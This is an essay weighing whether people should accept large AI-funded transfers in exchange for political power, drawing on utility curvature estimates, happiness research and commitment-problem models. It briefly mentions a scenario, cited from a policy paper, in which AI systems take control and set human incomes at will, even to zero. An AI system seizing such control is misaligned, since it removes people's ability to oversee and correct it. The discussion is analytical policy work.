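# Trading Power for AI-Funded Wealth: Diminishing Marginal Utility and the Stakes of Relative Power

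## The offer of wealth for power, and the argument for refusing it

Advanced AI could make a society far richer while leaving most of its members with less control over it. If machines did nearly all paid work, they would produce enormous income, which would go first to whoever owned or commanded the machines. The owners, or a government allied with them, could share the money widely and still make the decisions themselves. One argument for refusing such an arrangement is that extra wealth matters less and less to people who already have enough, while power determines whether they can count on keeping any of it.

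The offer would raise the spending of a household that now lives on $40,000 a year a hundredfold, to $4 million at today's prices. In return, its members would lose any effective say over the people who control AI and the state. Elections might continue, but no result would change who commands the AI systems, the police or the army. Because machines would do the work, a strike would stop nothing. The household would receive its money every month but could not force anyone to keep paying it.

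Consumption means the goods and services a person uses, measured here as a multiple of what that person uses today, so the offer moves the household from 1 to 100. A transfer is a payment or benefit that people receive without selling work or property for it. Marginal utility is the gain in wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. An extra $1,000 a year may pay a poor family's heating bill, but a family spending $4 million a year would hardly notice it. Relative power is how far one party can use votes, law, ownership, withheld labour or force to get its way when another resists. Economic growth can raise everyone's consumption at once but not everyone's relative power, because one party gains relative power only as another loses it.

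### The argument in four steps

1. Extra consumption adds less and less to a person's wellbeing as consumption rises.
2. Relative power decides whether a person's later consumption and safety are secure.
3. Power, once lost, is hard to regain.
4. So, beyond some level, no transfer makes up for the power a person gives up to get it.

The claim about extra consumption is partly empirical. Researchers can test it against what people report about their lives and the risks they accept for money. It is also partly a value judgement, since it assumes that wellbeing is what should be counted.

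The claim that power secures later consumption is empirical and disputed. Its defenders start from the payer's motives. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that owners of capital and workers have depended on each other throughout history, and that capable AI and humanoid robots would end this dependence. Elites would then have no incentive to support a universal basic income, which is regular cash paid by the state to everyone. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with catastrophic results. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an even more extreme case, in which AI systems themselves take control. They could then set human incomes at any level, including zero, and policies for sharing wealth would become irrelevant.

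Others expect the payments to last. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, predict that most people will share in the wealth from full automation. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to groups whose labour it does not value highly, above all the elderly. This is good evidence that transfers can outlast the market value of people's work, but weaker evidence that payments would last under the offer, because pensioners in a democracy can vote, while people who accepted the offer would have given up power.

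How hard it would be to regain power is also an empirical question, though history offers no close precedent. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives several reasons to expect it to be hard. If machines do all economic and military work, people have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to apply. Human dictators die, whereas a government run by AI systems could preserve a ruler's values indefinitely. A single world power would face no outside threat. These reasons apply to an almost complete loss of power under very capable AI. People who give up only some of their power may keep the means of winning it back.

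These premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, because wellbeing could rise by less and less with each gain in consumption and still have no ceiling. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never passes 2, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number, even though its terms also shrink towards zero. If wellbeing rises without limit as consumption grows, a large enough transfer can outweigh any fixed chance, short of certainty, of a finite disaster, although the transfer may have to be absurdly large. If wellbeing has a ceiling, there can be risks that no amount of money justifies. Anyone who defends the conclusion on grounds of risk therefore has to address that ceiling, as well as how likely and how severe the disaster is.

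Another argument for refusing the offer does not depend on the risk of non-payment. On some philosophical views, political power is valuable in itself, so a person who sells it loses something even if every payment arrives. John Rawls made an older argument of this kind, ranking basic liberties above economic gains. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about value.

### L Rudolf L's essay and what followed

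L Rudolf L's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (28 December 2024) is an influential statement of the worry. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The essay assumes more advanced AI that does nearly all mental and physical work better and more cheaply than people, so most human labour has almost no market value.

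L Rudolf L did not think poverty was the main danger. Governments could fund a basic income from AI wealth, and with enough growth even charity might be enough. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to double about 16 times for the gift to reach $500,000 for every person on Earth, which would not take long in an economy that doubled every few months. Material comfort could still be at risk, according to the essay, if growth is slower or if the arrival of AI actively strips much of the world's population of power.

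L Rudolf L worried that people would lose influence and society would stop changing. Today a rich investor who wants results has to find talented people and persuade them, and some will refuse, whereas an AI that does research can be copied by anyone who can pay for the computing. Ordinary people would also lose leverage over the state. A government now has to care when an important sector strikes or part of the army threatens a coup, but it would have much less reason to care once AI ran both the economy and the military. Outsiders would mostly lose the chance to rise through such means as founding a company or making a scientific discovery, and those who held capital at the start would keep their lead. In the essay's best case, the world resembles a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives very well but hardly anyone without capital can affect anything beyond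 their own circle.

Many readers took L Rudolf L's essay to be about money. Scott Alexander, replying on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised it as a prediction of permanent wealth inequality, in which everyone's savings would grow at the same rate and so nobody would catch up. L Rudolf L added a note to correct that reading, explaining that the main point was that society would have weaker incentives to care about people while existing powers became more effective and harder to dislodge. The difference matters for the offer because a household whose consumption has risen to 100 times its present level may not mind that somebody else's has risen to a million times, but it has more reason to mind that nobody needs its consent.

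The essay did not recommend refusing every bargain. It urged people to "lock in that benevolence while we have leverage", meaning that they should agree on terms early and have good reason to expect those terms to hold.

In April 2025, a revised version of the essay, which Rudolf Laine had written under the name L Rudolf L, became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, a longer series by Luke Drago and Laine. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) holds that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power, by voting or by credible threats. An actor whose revenue comes from AI loses the first reason. Drago and Laine expect autocracies with such AI to lose the second as well, since surveillance and drones would make revolt hopeless.

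According to the 2025 series, most people would by default be unable to support themselves and would at best live on charity from the powerful. The series grants that abundance could cushion the loss of power, but advises worrying about the long-run stability of "any arrangement where you have no power". The 2024 essay had mainly described people who live well without influence. The argument from risk depends on the later series' claim that, without influence, they may not go on living well. Someone who accepts only the earlier worry has to object to the offer on other grounds, such as the value of influence itself or of a society that outsiders can change.

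### Forms the exchange can take

The offer need not be written down. Political scientists have long studied a similar exchange, the "authoritarian bargain", which *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef, 2009) defines as an implicit arrangement in which citizens give up political influence in exchange for public spending. In Mexico, the Institutional Revolutionary Party gave organised labour numerous benefits for many years, and the unions supported its restrictions on political freedom. Rulers of oil-rich Middle Eastern states have used welfare spending to hold off demands for political reform.

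With AI, the exchange of power for wealth could happen gradually. *Position* (2026), which supports a "token tax" on AI, follows Jan Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment in arguing that as AI replaces people as the main source of growth, governments need their citizens' support less and respond to them less. No one proposes a deal, so people never get the chance to refuse one. They would have to act beforehand, so the paper proposes passing the tax while governments still have an incentive to do so. If power is instead seized suddenly, as in a coup, payments afterwards may keep people quiet, but they will have had no choice about losing power.

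The exchange can also involve some power or all of it. Desai and colleagues treat transfers and political influence as two goods that a ruler can combine in different amounts. In their model citizens accept the ruler's package when

u(S/N) + v(x) ≥ p[u(R/N) + 1] + (1 − p)v(x_r).

The left side is what they get by accepting, which is the utility u of their share of the transfers S, divided among N people, plus the value v they place on the policy x. The right side is what they can expect from an uprising that succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, they capture all the income R that the ruler controls and set their own preferred policy, which has a value of 1. If it fails, they get no transfers, and the policy is the ruler's preferred one, x_r.

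As p rises, the ruler must offer both more money and more political rights. At p = 0 the right-hand side shrinks to v(x_r), and the ruler can satisfy the condition without paying or conceding anything. The model leaves out goodwill, so a generous ruler might offer more than it requires. When Desai and colleagues tested the model on 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999, the results generally fitted its predictions, although the bargain tended to break down in military and highly repressive regimes. This suggests that giving up some power can be a stable bargain if people keep enough of it to make the ruler go on paying.

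Partial surrenders of power can add up, however. Carvalho retells an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt offers to solve America's problems in exchange for a hundred-year lease on Ohio. The government agrees, later botches the yogurt's economic plan, and has to hand over supreme executive power in return for a rescue. Carvalho takes the yogurt to stand for the human elite that AI may create. Each trade looks reasonable at the time, but the government makes the second from a weaker position.

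Finally, it matters whether one person sells a share of power or a whole population does. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) gives an example with three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and build on it, which would leave each neighbour worse off by θ. The neighbours decide by majority vote. The developer promises each of them slightly more than θ, payable only if that neighbour votes yes together with exactly one other. If the other two both vote no, the sale fails regardless of the third vote, and if both vote yes, it goes through regardless. If they split, a yes from the third neighbour decides the matter and earns a payment that more than covers the loss. Voting yes is never worse and sometimes better, so all three vote yes. Because no single vote was then decisive, the developer gets the sale approved without paying any of the bribes.

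The result holds for any number of voters, but only if the buyer can make believable promises and, as the 2007 version of *Bribing Voters* stresses, reward decisive votes differently from other votes. A secret ballot makes this harder, and Dal Bó recommends one for general elections. Binding agreements among voters also weaken the buyer.

National elections are therefore harder to buy than a committee of neighbours, but the same gap between private and collective interest remains. A single household that gives up its vote for a hundredfold rise in consumption gets an excellent deal, because the votes of millions of others still protect it. If every household accepts, that protection disappears. The argument for refusing is thus much stronger as advice to a population than as advice to one household.

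### What a judge of the offer has to settle

The first question is how much a hundredfold rise in consumption would add to the lives of people who already have enough. The second is whether the transfers would continue once the recipients could no longer enforce them, perhaps simply because sharing would cost the powerful so little.

These answers help determine the break-even risk, the probability of loss at which accepting and refusing the exchange are equally good. Loss means that people who gave up power no longer receive payment or protection. This could leave them at today's living standard, destitute, or dead, and the break-even risk differs greatly between these cases. A fair comparison also has to count the dangers of refusal, since people who keep their votes today may lose them later.

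This kind of calculation may not match what people want, so it also matters what they demand in return for political power. On views like Rawls's, some of that power should not be for sale at any price. In practice, the choice is among proposals for sharing AI wealth, which differ in how much money they provide and how much control they leave with recipients.

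## How much extra consumption is worth once needs are met

Economists usually value consumption with a formula in which one number controls how quickly extra spending loses its worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the standard version to weigh the growth that AI might bring against the danger of human extinction:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1, and

u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

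Here c is consumption, with today's level set at 1, and u(c) is utility, the wellbeing a person gets from a year at that level. Marginal utility equals c^(−γ), so the curvature, γ (gamma), determines how fast it falls as consumption rises. To a household consuming 100 times as much as it does now, an extra dollar would be worth a hundredth of what it is worth today if γ is 1, and a ten-thousandth if γ is 2. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount, about 0.69, each time c doubles.

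The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all. Jones gives death a utility of zero, and when γ is above 1, life would have a lower utility than death unless ū were large enough. Typical estimates value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million. Over 40 remaining years that comes to $250,000 a year, about six times average consumption of $40,000. Jones chooses ū to match, which makes it 6 when γ is 1 and 7 when γ is 2. Because ū is the same at every level of consumption, it cancels out of any comparison between two levels.

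When γ is above 1, the exponent 1 − γ is negative, which puts c in the denominator. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility is then 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 at twice that level and 6.99 at 100 times. As c grows, 1/c shrinks toward zero, so utility approaches 7 but never reaches it. Economists call this bounded utility. A person who starts from today's consumption can gain at most 1/(γ − 1), however rich they become. With γ = 1, known as log utility, there is no ceiling, because ln c eventually exceeds any number.

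The table gives the gain in utility from multiplying today's consumption. A gain of 1 is what a person would get from doubling consumption if every extra dollar added as much utility as the first.

| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.94 | 0.999 |
| Any amount, however large | no ceiling | below 2 | below 1 |

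If γ is 2, a household on $40,000 a year gets most of the possible benefit from the first tenfold rise, to $400,000. Raising the offer from there to $4 million adds only 0.09 to utility. Under log utility, every tenfold rise adds 2.3.

Marginal utility diminishes in all three columns, as it does whenever γ is above zero. At γ = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in consumption would still add 18 to utility. An argument against every possible transfer needs utility to have a ceiling, which it has only when γ is above 1. Someone who objects only to the hundredfold offer doesn't need that ceiling, but does have to show that the gain, whether 4.6 or 0.99, is small compared with what the household puts at risk.

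### Estimates of curvature

In *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2007), Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimated γ from six surveys, which together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 and supplied about 212,000 observations. Respondents aged 30 to 55 rated their happiness or life satisfaction and reported their household income, which stood in for consumption. The economists controlled for age, sex, education, marriage and employment, then tried values of γ from 0 to 3 to see which fitted the answers best. The best value was between 1.19 and 1.34 in every survey, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37).

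At γ = 1.26, a hundredfold rise in consumption adds 2.7, and the ceiling is about 3.8. The ceiling is very sensitive to the estimate of γ, and would be 6.3 at the lower end of the interval and 2.7 at the upper end.

Happiness scales stop at 10, which may bias this method. In an older experiment, people judged how long noises lasted. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings rose too slowly for the longer noises, but on a scale with no top, the ratings were roughly proportional to the true durations. If people compress their happiness ratings in the same way, surveys will exaggerate γ. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this, but correcting for it lowered their estimate only to 1.24. The correction assumes that random error in people's answers is equally large at every level of true happiness, which nobody can check directly.

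Economists who advise on long-term public projects must also choose a value for γ, because it determines how much a benefit is worth to richer future generations. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed researchers who had published on the subject in leading journals. The 173 who recommended a value gave answers from 0 to 5, with a mean of 1.35. The median and the most common answer were both 1.

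These are policy recommendations, and the respondents may have meant different things by γ, which here can reflect a dislike of inequality between generations or of risk, as well as the falling value of money to one person. They were also thinking about ordinary growth. On average they forecast 1.7% annual growth in consumption per person, which multiplies it by about 5 in a century. A hundredfold rise at that rate would take about 270 years.

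People's attitudes to financial risk give another estimate. If marginal utility falls quickly, losing $1,000 hurts more than gaining $1,000 helps, so a person with a high γ will pay more to avoid a gamble. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from how people's spending over time relates to their investment returns. Publication bias had made the1 published estimates too high on average. After correction, the mean was 1 for studies in economics and between 2 and 7 for studies in finance.

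Choices are an indirect guide to wellbeing, because people often predict badly how an outcome will feel. Choices also give inconsistent estimates of γ. Layard and colleagues cite a study of game shows in which contestants were almost indifferent to risk, which implies a γ near zero, and a study of insurance in which buyers behaved as if γ were above 10.

Most of this evidence favours a γ between 1 and about 1.4, though financial behaviour points to higher values. This is awkward for the argument because utility has a ceiling only if γ is above 1. The best evidence for a ceiling is that the confidence interval from the happiness surveys lies wholly above 1, but that interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that γ changes as people become very rich. The estimates differ less for the hundredfold offer, where a γ of 1 implies a gain of 4.6 and a γ of 1.37 implies a gain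 of 2.2.

### Income and happiness

Psychologists have studied income and daily mood without assuming any formula. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional wellbeing rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. In 2021 Killingsworth reported in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* that it kept rising. His phone app had asked 33,391 employed American adults how they felt right then, typically three times a day for several weeks, with answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. If the scale measures utility faithfully, this pattern corresponds to γ = 1.

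Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the app data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three traced part of the conflict to the questions in the 2010 study. Those were yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether the person had smiled a lot, and most people with high incomes gave the happy answer to nearly all of them. The answers could therefore distinguish miserable people from the rest, but not happy people from very happy ones.

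In the app data, happiness among the least happy 15 to 20% rose with income up to about $100,000 and then flattened. For people in the middle of the happiness range it kept rising, and for the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The three psychologists suggest that money cannot relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement and clinical depression.

The effects were small. The correlation between happiness and log income was 0.09, and median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000. If the same logarithmic trend continued, a hundredfold rise in income would add about eight points. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache. A hundredfold difference is a little more than three fourfold steps, so if the effect is logarithmic,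 it would matter about as much as a headache at most. The data cited to show that money never stops helping also show that it helps only a little. Log utility has no ceiling, but when its slope is this shallow, even an enormous transfer may only modestly improve how people feel.

Two later analyses of the app data disagree about whether happiness flattens at high incomes. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, estimated the bend point from the data instead of fixing it at $100,000, and found a plateau above about $200,000 a year. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, did not impose a bend and found only weak evidence of flattening, even among unhappy people. Arslan also points out that there are few observations above $200,000. The data therefore give little support for either a plateau or a continued rise above that income.

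Killingsworth later found that millionaires and billionaires were significantly happier than people who earned more than $500,000 a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that he compared the life satisfaction of more than 33,000 American workers with answers that earlier researchers had collected from millionaires around the world and from members of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. On a 7-point scale, people on low incomes averaged just above 4, and the wealthiest groups came close to 6. The gap in life satisfaction between the wealthy and people earning $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times the gap between those middle earners and people on low incomes.

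These differences are much larger than those in daily mood, partly because the questions differ. People judging their lives as a whole may be thinking of their achievements, and nobody asked the wealthy groups how they felt from moment to moment.

### Beyond the range of the data

Hardly any of these studies include people who could spend the $4 million a year promised to the household. CBS News reports that the wealthy people in Killingsworth's comparison had assets of between $3 million and $7.9 million. Spending 4% of that a year would give them $120,000 to $316,000, or three to eight times the household's present budget. Members of the Forbes 400 could spend $4 million a year, but researchers have questioned very few of them. When Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues reviewed earlier work on the happiness of millionaires, they found a single sample, of 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list each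 worth more than $125 million.

The data on those 49 people also don't come from an experiment. Wealth may have made them more satisfied, or satisfied and energetic people may be better at becoming wealthy. Lotteries come closer to a fair test, but the prizes have been much smaller. Donnelly and colleagues describe a study of 137 people who won about $200,000 on average. The winners were under more mental stress in the year of the win, and their psychological wellbeing had improved slightly after two years.

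The surveys behind the estimate of 1.26 have a similar limit. Layard and colleagues left out the 5% of observations at each end of the income range because they suspected errors or temporary changes in income, and because happiness showed no clear relationship with income there. Extending a fitted curve beyond such data can give absurd results. To test for a bend in the relationship between happiness and log income in the World Values Survey, the same economists fitted happiness to log income and its square. The curve peaks at about 31 times a country's average income and then turns down, which would mean that more money made people less happy. The downturn comes from the choice of equation, since hardly anyone in the survey was that rich.

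A more basic problem is that nearly all these studies compare richer and poorer people in the same society. Besides consuming more, rich people have higher status than their neighbours, have other people working for them, and have easier access to politicians. Under the offer, everyone would become rich together, so nobody would gain rank, and everyone would lose power. Today's millionaires may get some of their satisfaction from status and power, in which case the data overstate what the money alone is worth.

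Comparing whole societies avoids part of this problem, but the comparisons don't reach high enough levels of consumption. Jones estimates that American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries and have grown about 18-fold since 1870. Both comparisons start from what Americans today would consider poverty. No society has started out comfortable and then become 100 times richer, so any estimate of the offer's value assumes that a curve fitted to ordinary incomes still holds far beyond them.

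### Products that do not exist yet

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that extending today's utility curve is a mistake, because growth brings new things to buy. He imagines a society, named after the medieval Golden Horde, whose only product is horses. Economists there would find that utility approaches a ceiling as people acquire more horses. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. The ceiling those economists found would not apply to wealth once there were other things to buy.

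Trammell models this by giving people bounded utility from each product and letting the number of products, L, grow. People divide their consumption equally among the products, and the ceiling on total utility is L/(γ − 1), so doubling the number of products doubles the ceiling. The marginal utility of money depends on consumption per product. If consumption rises a hundredfold while the range of products rises tenfold, marginal utility falls only as much as it would after a tenfold rise in consumption with no new products. At γ = 2, an extra dollar would then add a hundredth as much utility as it does now, instead of the ten-thousandth it would add without the new products.

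A product raises the ceiling only if no quantity of older products could replace it. A smartphone would qualify in a society that had only horses, but a loaf of bread twice the usual size would not, because people could already buy two loaves. Treatments that lengthen life may be the most valuable new products.

Trammell concludes, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), that standard models overstate how far growth will turn people from consumption towards other goods. Political power would be one of those other goods. New products might also explain why people avoid financial risk as if γ were high, yet save for a richer future as if it were low. This makes sense if they expect there to be new things worth buying by then.

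The same reasoning makes a "hundredfold" rise harder to interpret. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, and performances grow by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music as well. But they gradually shift nearly all their spending to music, so measured growth in consumption falls towards 1%. Two offers that both raise measured consumption a hundredfold could therefore differ greatly in value, if one brought many new kinds of product and the other only more of the existing ones.

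This is a good objection to any claim that wellbeing has a fixed ceiling, since surveys of people who buy today's products cannot measure the value of products nobody has invented. It is weaker against the claim that extra money will matter less. In Trammell's own model, marginal utility still falls whenever consumption grows faster than the range of products, and Trammell finds it plausible that people in rich countries are already close to the ceiling for the present range.

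New products are also not a clear reason to accept the exchange. If AI leads to new medicines and arts, people who kept their power could enjoy them too, perhaps on a smaller budget, so the exchange adds only what the extra money would buy. If consumption remains valuable at high levels, people who depend on transfers also have more to lose when the payments stop.

### People who are still poor

The claim that extra consumption matters little applies only to people who already have enough, and much of the world's population does not. Someone who consumes a fiftieth of the American average starts at c = 0.02. If γ is 1.5, reaching the American average would add 12.1 to that person's utility, six times the most that an average American could gain from unlimited wealth. Under log utility it would add 3.9, and at γ = 2 it would add 49. A high γ makes the offer less attractive to a comfortable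 household but much more attractive to a destitute one. Jones similarly expects poor people to accept greater risks to their lives than rich people would for the chance of a much higher living standard.

The figure of 49 is too high to take literally. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility turns negative below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, so the formula implies that much of humanity has a life worse than death. Jones chose ū to fit Americans, and a single γ of 2 cannot describe everyone from the very poor to billionaires. But the direction of the result does not depend on these details. The phone-app data show the same pattern within the United States. Killingsworth and colleagues found that, for incomes below $100,000, happiness rose with income nearly twice as fast among the unhappiest 5% as around the 35th percentile of happiness.

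The first premise of the argument for refusal therefore fails for people in poverty. They have strong reason to want a transfer, and those whose governments already ignore them may have little power to give up. However, they would get most of the benefit by the time their consumption reached the American average. At γ = 1.5, rising from a fiftieth of that average to the average adds 12.1 units of utility, and a further hundredfold rise adds only 1.8. Poverty is a strong reason to pay people enough to live comfortably, but it does little to justify paying them $4 million a year. Nor does it show that they should give up power for the transfer, unless they have no other way to get it.

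### Aims that never run out

Some people want money for purposes other than their own comfort, which may never be fully met. Suppose a donor can prevent one death for every $5,000. The thousandth life matters as much as the first, so a budget 100 times as large does 100 times as much good, as long as there are deaths left to prevent at that price. In the formula, this is γ = 0, and a hundredfold rise adds 99. Someone devoted to protecting wild animals or spreading a religion might value extra money similarly. For such people, neither the falling value of personal consumption nor the happiness data is a reason to refuse the trade.

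Yet everyone would receive transfers under the offer, so the people the donor used to help could pay for their own medicine, and there might be few deaths left to prevent for $5,000 each. That would be excellent for the world, but it would remove the donor's reason for wanting more money to give.

Political aims face a different difficulty, because success depends on what others spend. If all sides in a dispute have 100 times their old budgets, none of them gains an advantage over the others. Whoever controls the AI systems would have far more to spend than any of them, and could forbid spending on causes that threatened that control.

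The offer's value to people with such aims therefore depends on whether they can achieve them by buying things. A household with $4 million a year could run a large sanctuary for farm animals. But if it wanted a law against factory farming, it would have to give legislators a reason to listen, and it would have given up its means of doing so. Anyone who wants future generations to be able to change how society works would have the same problem. In L Rudolf L's best case, the rich and static version of Norway, that person would have plenty of money but almost no way to use it for that purpose.

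## Whether promised transfers last once the recipients have lost power

A household that accepts the offer gives up its power at once but receives the money over decades, so the payer has what it wanted long before most of the payments fall due. The payer may then have no reason to keep its promise, and nobody may be able to force it to. Political economists call this a commitment problem. Even a sincere founder of the scheme may change priorities, or may die or lose office and leave a successor who promised nothing to decide whether the payments continue.

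### The payer's choice

A game with two periods shows when the promise holds. In the first period, the population hands over power and the payer promises transfers worth T a year. In the second, the payer decides whether to send them. Stopping saves T but also has costs. The recipients may punish the payer or withdraw something it needs, and other powerful people or countries may stop trusting it. If C stands for all these costs together, a payer that cares only about its own wealth and power goes on paying when

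C ≥ T.

The promise affects this condition only if breaking it raises C, for instance by angering people who can harm the payer. The population can make the same calculation before it agrees. If it expects C to be smaller than T, it should not value the offer at T.

In a hypothetical country, households together consume 1 unit a year today. AI raises output to 200 units, and the payer promises the households 100. The table uses invented figures to compare what the payer would lose by stopping the transfers while people still do much of the work with what it would lose once AI does that work.

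| Cost to the payer of stopping | People do much of the work | AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost in a general strike | 120 | 0 |
| Uprising (chance of success × 200 units) | 40 (20% chance) | 10 (5% chance) |
| Lost trust among other powerful people and countries | 15 | 15 |
| Total, C | 175 | 25 |

While people do much of the work, stopping the transfers would save the payer 100 but cost it 175, so the payer keeps paying. Once AI does the work, stopping would cost only 25. The payer would then pay at most 25 to avoid that cost, so the transfers would fall from 100 to 25 or less.

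That would break the promise without ruining anyone. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, a fall in consumption from 100 to 25 lowers utility from 6.99 to 6.96. Even weak leverage is worth a lot against a payer this rich. Keeping the households at today's living standard costs 1 unit a year, and an uprising with a 1 in 200 chance of taking all 200 units would cost the payer the same amount on average. The recipients would end up destitute only if they lost almost every means of hurting the payer, which is an objection to assuming that a loss of power leads straight to poverty.

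One answer is that the payer can reduce C. If surveillance costing 2 units a year removed the risk of an uprising, it would save the payer up to 10. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a similar calculation between states, where one attacks another because eliminating a threat costs less than maintaining the forces to deter it indefinitely. Large transfers could also make the recipients more dangerous, since households with $4 million a year can fund an opposition. A payer who feared this would gain more than T by stopping.

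Two periods may seem too few, because the payer and the recipients would deal with each other for many years. Repeated dealings do make some promises hold. Suppose that each year the recipients supply something worth B to the payer, such as their labour, and would withdraw it for good if a payment failed to arrive. The payer values a gain next year at a fraction δ (delta) of the same gain now. Paying for ever is worth (B − T)/(1 − δ) to the payer. Taking this year's B without paying for it is worth B, with nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good when

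T ≤ δB.

If δ is 0.95, people whose work is worth 120 can count on transfers of up to 114. People whose work is worth nothing have nothing to withhold, so even long dealings with a patient payer can't secure them any transfers.

### No one to enforce the contract

A household that lends money also gives up something now for payments later, but it can go to court if the borrower doesn't pay. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) explains why courts can't provide this protection when the parties are bargaining over control of the state. Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain without cost and make binding contracts will reach an efficient arrangement, no matter who holds which rights at the start. If the same were true of politics, rulers and citizens would always choose the policies that produced the most wealth and then compensate the people who lost out.

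Acemoglu objects that whoever controls the state cannot sign a binding contract, because no higher authority can enforce it. A ruler who keeps power can promise not to seize what citizens produce, but the citizens cannot hold the ruler to that promise. Similarly, a ruler who offers to step down in return for a pension cannot make the people who take over pay it. In either case, a bargain that would benefit both sides may never happen.

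*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, tested this reasoning. Players with more ways to make commitments reached better joint outcomes, even when using those commitments required redistributing political power. This supports the logic but doesn't show how rulers behave, because laboratory games have low stakes and an experimenter who enforces the rules.

The English philosopher Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He proposed that everyone give their power to a sovereign, who would punish people for breaking promises. This may secure the promises that subjects make to one another. But in Hobbes's account the subjects make the founding agreement among themselves, each giving up the right of self-government on condition that the others do the same, and afterwards nobody is left who could punish the sovereign for breaking a promise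 to them.

Hobbes also thought, in chapter 11, that comfortable people keep seeking more power partly because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they need to live well. The argument for refusing the offer relies on the same reasoning, which also applies to the payer. Hobbes observed that kings, who have the most power, still work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad. A payer with almost complete control might take away the recipients' remaining leverage out of fear, even with no wish to save money.

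### One concession after another

Whether people can protect themselves by giving up only part of their power depends on how much each concession strengthens the other side. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, the political scientist Fearon (1996) modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory, which is valuable in itself and also improves its holder's chance of winning a war. In every round, one state proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or fights a war that eliminates the loser. Fearon suggests that the two sides could also be a dictator and an opposition group, with civil war as the alternative to agreement.

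Suppose the ruler holds a share x of the country's resources and would win a fight with probability p(x). If fighting does little damage and neither side minds risk, a division is stable when x is about equal to p(x), because neither side could then expect to gain much by fighting. If holding 60% of the resources gives the ruler an 80% chance of winning, the population cannot credibly refuse to give up more, and each concession raises the ruler's chances again. If it gives the ruler only a 55% chance, the population can win some of the resources back.

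Fearon found that when small gains in territory greatly improve the odds of victory, the side that starts weaker loses everything or nearly everything. When territory has little effect on the odds, almost any starting point leads to a stable and roughly equal division. A partial exchange is therefore much safer if the power people keep can still protect them after the ruler has grown stronger. Independent courts and a citizen army might offer this protection, as long as the ruler cannot use the power already gained to take them over.

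The weaker side is just willing to accept each new demand, so war never breaks out as its position worsens. Near the end, it gives up quietly because a hopeless war would only add to its losses. A population could lose everything in this way without ever reaching a step at which resistance made sense, so the absence of protest would be poor evidence that people were content with the bargain.

This peaceful decline requires power to shift smoothly. If a river or mountain range divides the two states, the one that gains land on the far side may suddenly become much stronger. It cannot credibly promise not to use that advantage, so the other state may prefer to fight at once. Handing over control of an automated army could be a similar concession, because it might leave a population unable to defend itself.

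Powell shows that large, rapid shifts of power explain several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately, including preventive wars and disputes over territory that affects future strength, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938. For example, suppose that a population could expect to secure half of the country's wealth every year by resisting now, but will have no means of resisting once AI has replaced it. To match that, the payer would have to give it half of the wealth every year, but will have no reason to do so after the shift. Even handing over everything the country produces this year would be worth only two years of half shares, so a population that cares about the more distant future would still do better by resisting, unless fighting would do it too much harm.

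Demanding payment in advance limits what people can gain, because the payer has only today's wealth to offer and most of the wealth from AI will come later. The payer could transfer shares in AI companies, which are claims on that later wealth, but the recipients would rely on courts and a government that the payer would soon control.

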